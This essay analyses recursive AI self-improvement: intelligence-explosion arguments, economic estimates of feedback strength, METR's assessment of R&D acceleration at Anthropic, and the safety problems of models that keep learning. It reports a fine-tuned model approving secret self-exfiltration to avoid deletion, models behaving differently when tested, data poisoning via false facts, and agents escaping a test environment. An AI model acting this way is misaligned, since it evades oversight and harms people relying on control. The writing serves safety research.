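If AI systems build better successors, and those build better ones still, the gains could grow from one round to the next or dwindle to nothing. The intelligence explosion argument concludes that they would carry AI far beyond human ability. It needs three premises:

1. AI systems can improve AI systems.
2. An improved system is better at improving AI systems.
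3. Further improvements don't get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them.

Good stated the first two premises in 1965 and took the third for granted when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the first two could also hold if each machine beat the last by a smaller and smaller margin.

The philosopher David Chalmers dealt with this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His version relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its builder, the fiftieth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers thought that opponents would do best to attack this thesis. Perhaps a 10% increase yields only 5% in the next generation and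 2.5% in the one after, in which case the total gain never gets much beyond 20%.

### The critics and the replies to them

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, disputed the idea of intelligence behind the argument. He argued that what a person can achieve depends on her body, upbringing and tools, and on the knowledge other people have written down. No human brain has designed a greater intelligence by itself, and in his view, if people ever do so, it will be the work of a civilization. He concluded that a better brain alone, in a machine or a person, would soon be limited by its surroundings.

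Yudkowsky replied in the same year that surroundings can't explain everything. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't become an engineer, so differences between brains must matter a great deal. An AI system also starts with most of what civilization has written down, and it can run as thousands of copies that share their results. These are good replies to the claim that a mind can't improve much without a civilization around it. But having that written knowledge and running many copies don't help the system learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

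Chollet also argued that when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) and adds that good ideas get harder to find. He cites an estimate that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains at tasks such as chess.

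The chip industry had to hire those extra researchers, but AI research could produce its own. If the supply of capable AI researchers grew fast enough, ideas could get harder to find without slowing AI research.

The chess evidence depends on how one measures progress. Each 100-point lead in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8. Someone who gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly by rating and exponentially by odds, and neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. Thorstad is right that defenders of the argument seldom show why the gains shouldn't shrink, but his historical examples don't establish that they would shrink in AI research.

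### What the third premise requires

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the third premise. Let *r* be the gain from one round divided by the gain from the round before. If the first round adds *g*, the total is

*g* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …),

which equals *g* ÷ (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.5, the later rounds together add only as much as the first one did, so the total is twice the first gain. With *r* at 1 or above, the sum has no limit. The table starts from a first gain of 10 points on some scale.

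| *r* | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 573 | none |

After three rounds, progress looks much the same whether each gain is 0.9 or 1.1 times the one before, especially if the measurements are noisy. After twenty rounds, the total gain at a ratio of 0.9 is approaching its ceiling, and the total at 1.1 is far larger. A ratio below 1 isn't necessarily reassuring, since the gains at 0.9 eventually add up to ten times the first one, which could still change the world if the first gain is large.

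The rounds may also get shorter. If each adds the same amount but takes half as long as the last, and the first takes a year, then infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Physical limits would stop this speedup well before that, and *r* would probably change as the rounds continued.

### What sets the ratio

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace the single ratio with measurable quantities. The main one is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms cut the computing time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

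In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They multiply three quantities to get the strength of this loop:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability.

The product corresponds to *r*. If *r* exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and chips, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. If *r* is below 1, progress needs growing inputs to keep up its pace.

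The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. The return already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find, because it compares what researchers discovered with the effort they put in.

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to it, which makes the third quantity 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have reached that threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

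Nobody has measured that effect directly. For a rough estimate, the economists took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This comes to about 9% per point, so *r* is about 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6. At that ratio, an outside push to research would eventually have about 2.4 times its direct effect before its effect stopped growing. The true *r* is probably lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain.

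They therefore judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on the growth rates they assumed. In one of the estimates they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. This would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

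### How scarce computing power lowers it

If a research project takes ten days of thinking and coding and ten days of running experiments on a fixed number of chips, an AI system that does the first part ten times as fast cuts the project from 20 days to 11. A second tenfold improvement cuts it only to 10.1. The first raised the pace of research by about 80% and the second by 9%, although the system improved by the same factor each time. Capability now has less effect on research, so *r* has fallen.

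AI developers depend heavily on experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A more capable system might get around a shortage of computing power by choosing more informative experiments or running them on smaller models. An attempt to measure how well extra research labor can replace extra chips was inconclusive.

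Computing power for training could also become scarce. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs. In the paper's extreme example, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing until the developer buys more chips.

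Progress could also come in spurts if AI helps with only some of the algorithms. For example, low-level code that already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, and then those gains end. On the other hand, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. The paper's estimate of *r* leaves out this economic loop, which would strengthen the feedback but work more slowly.

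In a research note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Did Anthropic's progress double?

METR has since examined one company, Anthropic, unusually closely. In August, Anthropic's public report had put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

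Another estimate came in September. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7.

On 5 November, the non-profit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited the assessment but did not pay for it, though it gave METR free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews.

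The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

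| Estimate | What it compares | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August, public | Research with and without AI's help | Below 2 |
| Anthropic, August, private | The same | Just below 2, possibly above |
| METR, index scores | Anthropic's models since October 2025 and before | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, all developers included | The same, with other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | Progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 and from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

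Anthropic and METR disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its work, whereas METR's main figure is the change in pace from all causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but is very unsure of that figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would then have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. That is close to Anthropic's private estimate, but less than a doubling due to AI alone.

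METR's evidence that AI is responsible is partly indirect. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one obvious alternative. Staff described AI mostly as an assistant. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey and for an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

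The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He may be right about the roadmap, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on a question where its team partly disagreed. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

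METR's estimate of the acceleration in index scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices made in the analysis. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent growth look faster by comparison. METR also lists reasons it could have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

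In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A faster pace or a rising one?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same technique later.

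This fits METR's finding that the acceleration looks smaller, at 1.4 times, when the data include every developer. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a roughly straight line, whereas feedback from AI should make the line keep bending upward. About a year of scores is too little to distinguish the two patterns. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and finds that it also fits a sudden jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

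Even if AI caused the whole doubling, *r* could still be well below 1. Suppose new staff and chips add 10 points of capability every year, and each year's total gain adds half its size to the next year's gain. The yearly gains are then 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, leveling off near 20, which is double the starting pace, although *r* is only 0.5. With an *r* of 1, the yearly gains would be 10, 20, 30, 40 and so on, and would never stop rising. Anthropic's inputs also kept growing during the year METR studied, so we can't conclude from a doubled pace that progress would accelerate without that growth.

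thezvi draws a more alarming conclusion. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. METR did report no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months. But it said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and that it wasn't confident in the current one.

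In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark trends describe real research. He compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work, and finds that the tasks AI can complete in practice are much shorter than the forecasts imply. At a required success rate of 80%, the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. He argues that benchmarks favor tasks a program can grade, and that research seldom consists of such tasks.

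Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so he hasn't shown that METR is wrong about that company. But his evidence bears on the weakest assumption in the economists' model. Benchmark scores are evidence about *r* only if higher scores make research go faster, which performance on a company's own research tasks measures more directly. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks for a related reason. Both findings could be true if models are improving quickly at problems with clear scores and slowly at deciding which problems to work on.

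### Where concept revision enters

Lasting concept revision would affect *r* mainly through the second quantity, the effect of capability on research. An agent with fixed weights begins each project with the same concepts, plus whatever notes it can retrieve. If it could also keep new ways of seeing a problem, what it learned from one failed approach would improve its next project. A more capable agent would learn more from each project, so every point of capability would add more to research than it does now.

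If models can't do this, that may be another bottleneck. Suppose, using made-up shares, that 80% of the effort in AI research goes into applying and combining known concepts, and that the other 20% requires new concepts that only people can supply. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast, because 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2) is roughly 3.6. However fast the first part becomes, the whole can't go more than five times as fast as it did originally. Progress would speed up a great deal at first, and *r* would then fall toward zero as researchers waited for new concepts.

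The real share may be very small, because Anthropic describes AI research as mostly scaling and fixing, and because successors can form new concepts during their own training. The limit might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system good only at narrow optimization could discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights while in use. If it did, a loop that had been slowing for lack of new concepts could speed up again.

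## What would self-revising models change for safety?

A company can rely on its safety tests after it releases a model because the weights stay fixed. If a model could revise its concepts during use and keep the revisions, the test results would gradually go out of date. The model's goals might change as well, because goals are stated in terms of concepts.

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought learning of this kind was still some way off for the most capable models. But users want models that remember corrections, and some companies are trying to provide them. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, Noeri has raised $110 million and plans to build models that keep learning after release.

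### Testing a model that keeps changing

The Oxford analysis describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot, which updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before its release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and can give only limited help with exploiting security holes. Over the next six months, it learns more about exploits from security researchers who use it for legitimate work. Users who argue with its refusals mostly have good reasons, so it starts to refuse less. It may also learn to be more careful when a request looks like a test. CodeBot has therefore changed since it passed its evaluation, even though nobody has attacked it.

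A model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. *Import AI 434* (Clark, 2025) describes research in which models' stated beliefs and behavior changed during a single conversation. Those changes end with the conversation, and if a harmful change comes from a stored document, someone can delete the document. By contrast, according to the Oxford analysis, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

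Learning could also damage a model's safety training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Catastrophic forgetting could therefore affect a model's refusals as well as its ability to use French.

Under the Oxford proposals, developers would measure how much a model has changed from the version evaluators tested, retest it if it has changed too much, and log what it learned. Developers could also check the internal mechanisms behind safe behavior. For example, if researchers had identified 50 features that produce refusals, they could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the model's behavior changed. But researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking features as a model learns.

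Even with such methods, the check could miss a revised concept. If CodeBot no longer classifies a certain kind of program as malware, it will write such programs even though all 50 refusal features still work.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that developers can't fully test a general-purpose system after every update, especially if it learns separately from each user. They propose measuring how the system's behavior could change as it learns. Copies of the system would go through long series of interactions in a sandbox, some scripted by evaluators, some with simulated users and some chosen by the system itself. Evaluators would periodically switch off each copy's learning and measure what it can do and what it tends to do. They could then estimate how often ordinary use leads to dangerous behavior and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it. They could also use records of these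 tests to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change.

Such forecasts could fail if small differences grow quickly. If the difference between two copies doubled every week, a difference of 0.001 on some scale would exceed 1 after ten weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. A system might also have several stable patterns of behavior, and sandbox tests could miss the bad ones no matter how many runs went well.

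Pacchiardi and colleagues don't claim that real systems behave this way, and recommend testing this on chat products and agents that already learn through context and memory. They also suggest limiting a system's learning before its behavior becomes hard to predict, and adding "circuit-breakers" that pause or undo that learning.

### When the concepts in a goal change

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when an agent replaces its ontology but its goal still refers to the old one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell what the goal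 requires, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are really five places. De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two models that lets each one best predict the other's results, both for movements and for what the agent senses. The value of a new place *s* is then

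U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*s*′ | *s*) × U_old(*s*′),

where φ(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that the translation matches *s* with the old place *s*′. In the best of ten computer searches, the new right end matched the old right end almost perfectly. The agent should therefore go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The middle of the five places was less clear, because it matched the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each. If the original goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the agent would now get half credit for standing in the middle, and that goal doesn't determine whether it should.

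De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It also requires an explicit list of states and their values, which a language model doesn't have. One alternative is to define the goal as receiving a reward signal, a goal that keeps its meaning when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal only stands in for what the designers want, and the agent might manipulate it.

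Something similar could still happen to a language model, even if its instructions stayed the same. Suppose a model is instructed never to recommend a harmful ingredient, and then comes to regard a vessel as an ingredient of whatever it holds. It would then warn people about tavrium cups, and its developers would probably welcome the warnings. But if a model instructed to protect people came to count AI systems as people, it might object when someone asked it to delete one.

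### Could a model reason its way to different goals?

A model might also reinterpret its goals by thinking about them. An agent that works on long tasks has to keep checking what each step is for, or it will waste time on steps that no longer help. The answer usually leads back to the user's request. The agent could then ask why it should follow that request, and it may find no clear answer, because training gave it tendencies and not an explicit top-level goal. It might decide that it should be helpful in the way its developers intended, or that preventing harm matters most and it should overrule people for their own safety. To choose between these, it might imagine situations very different from its training, such as being in charge of its own affairs. Good behavior during training is weaker evidence about what it would conclude in those situations.

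But reflection can also correct mistakes. A model that has learned to refuse every question about poisons might work out that the point of refusing is to prevent harm, and start telling parents which houseplants are toxic. A model with good values would also tend to use them when choosing between interpretations. Similarly, kind people have usually thought about their values as they grew up, and most have not reasoned themselves into cruelty.

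This reply is reasonable, but it depends on what keeps the reasoning from going wrong. People still feel sympathy after they reach a strange conclusion, and they have friends who object. A model may have nothing equivalent. It would also judge its new interpretation using its current concepts, so a serious mistake could look like a correction. If developers then trained the model on its conclusions, every later conversation would start from the new interpretation.

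### What happens when a model learns a new fact

In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) tested whether a belief about who counts as a person changes what a model does. He fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents of about 1,000 tokens each. They described a 2027 report by a fictional research group, which had studied 14 advanced AI agents with long-term memory and concluded that 11 were moral persons. After this training, the model accepted the claim on most measures of how deeply it held the belief.

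The model then answered 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen a user's bitcoin because it felt it deserved payment for degrading work. Another model judged whether each answer sided more with the human or the AI. The share that sided with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%. Putting a summary of the report in the original model's prompt had a larger effect.

Juggins also had an AI auditor converse with the model in seven scenarios, with about five runs each. In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although it wasn't one of the systems in the invented report. It also approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion, but said that disabling a shutdown would be wrong. In five other scenarios, which included deleting another AI system and choosing between a human's needs and an AI's, it behaved much like the original model. In the seventh,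 it fabricated tool calls, an error that had little to do with AI welfare.

The new belief seems to have affected the model mainly when a cue linked to the report appeared, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". This fits the earlier evidence that a model can store a fact without using it everywhere it applies. The experiment was small, and it compared the fine-tuned model with one that had no extra training, so some of the changes may have come from fine-tuning itself. Juggins adds in a footnote that a model's behavior may not show whether its values have changed. A model that starts to care about AI welfare may have new values, or it may still value persons and now count AIs among them.

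Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a different danger in training a model to state things it doesn't believe. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems, then asked it unrelated questions that test for harmful or deceptive attitudes. The share of misaligned responses rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong answers to more than 60% after training on the most wrong ones. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports had similar effects.

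They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts that the model strongly believed beforehand. For each fact, they produced two sets of false answers. For the first set, they told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. Both sets taught the model to state the falsehood, but for 11 of the 12 facts, the second set made the model less misaligned than the first set did. The more strongly a probe indicated that the model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it was.

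Two filters for harmful text each flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false-fact datasets, so developers can't rely on such filters to catch this kind of data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest testing both whether a model can recall an update and whether it believes it. A true update could cause the same trouble as a false one if it contradicts what the model learned earlier, but they did not test real changes that happened after the model's training, and they used only one fine-tuning method.

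This risk may be lower for a model that trains on its own conclusions, since it presumably finds them credible. Majority-vote training could be worse, because it can push a model toward an answer even when many of its own attempts reached different answers.

### When the reward is wrong every time

A flawed reward affects every round of training, whereas a mistaken fact may enter the training data only once. CodeBot's reward depends on whether users are satisfied, and a user who wants malware is satisfied when CodeBot writes it. Suppose CodeBot refuses 95% of dangerous requests, which is odds of 19 to 1, and each week's updates reduce those odds by a tenth. After one week it refuses 94.5%, a change that a test could easily miss. After half a year it refuses 55%, and after a year 7%. Developers would need to compare each version with the one evaluators first approved, because they would never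 see a large change if they compared it only with the previous week's.

The reward can also strengthen behavior that nobody meant to encourage. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model whose developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, which made it more likely to talk about goblins. That side effect was harmless and easy to notice, but a slight tendency to agree with users would be much harder to spot.

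Concept revision could make a flawed reward worse if the model also scored its own work. Suppose its concept of harm expanded to include annoying a user. It would then give its refusals low scores, and training on those scores would make it refuse less while its own measure of safety improved.

### Where people can step in

A model that changes itself during use could change many times a day, and differently for each user. If a company had a million personal versions and a safety test took one hour on one chip, testing each version once would take a million chip-hours, and many versions would have changed again before the testing was finished.

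If a system builds its successors as separate models, people can test each one, compare it with its predecessor and decide not to continue before it goes into use or starts building the next. This is an advantage, but a successor may differ from its predecessor far more than an updated model differs from its earlier self. If its training started from random weights, researchers would have to find its refusal features from scratch.

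Flaws can also pass from one generation of models to the next. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports one AI lab's warning that misalignment could compound with each generation and become harder to understand. If the older model helps write its successor's tests, it may leave out problems they share.

Testing between generations takes time, too. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*, a Japanese article about Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development, explains that rapid retraining adds to the work of filtering data, isolating models and monitoring them, and makes mistakes in each more likely. The tests can also go wrong. National Law Review describes a recent case in which a developer's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked outside systems. The developer noticed only after one of the targets had begun tracking the attack.

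A company could give self-revising models some of the same stopping points by saving what the models learn and adding it in separate, tested updates, much as companies now do with user feedback. Users would have to wait for the model to learn from their corrections, and a competitor that skipped the tests could offer a model that learned immediately.
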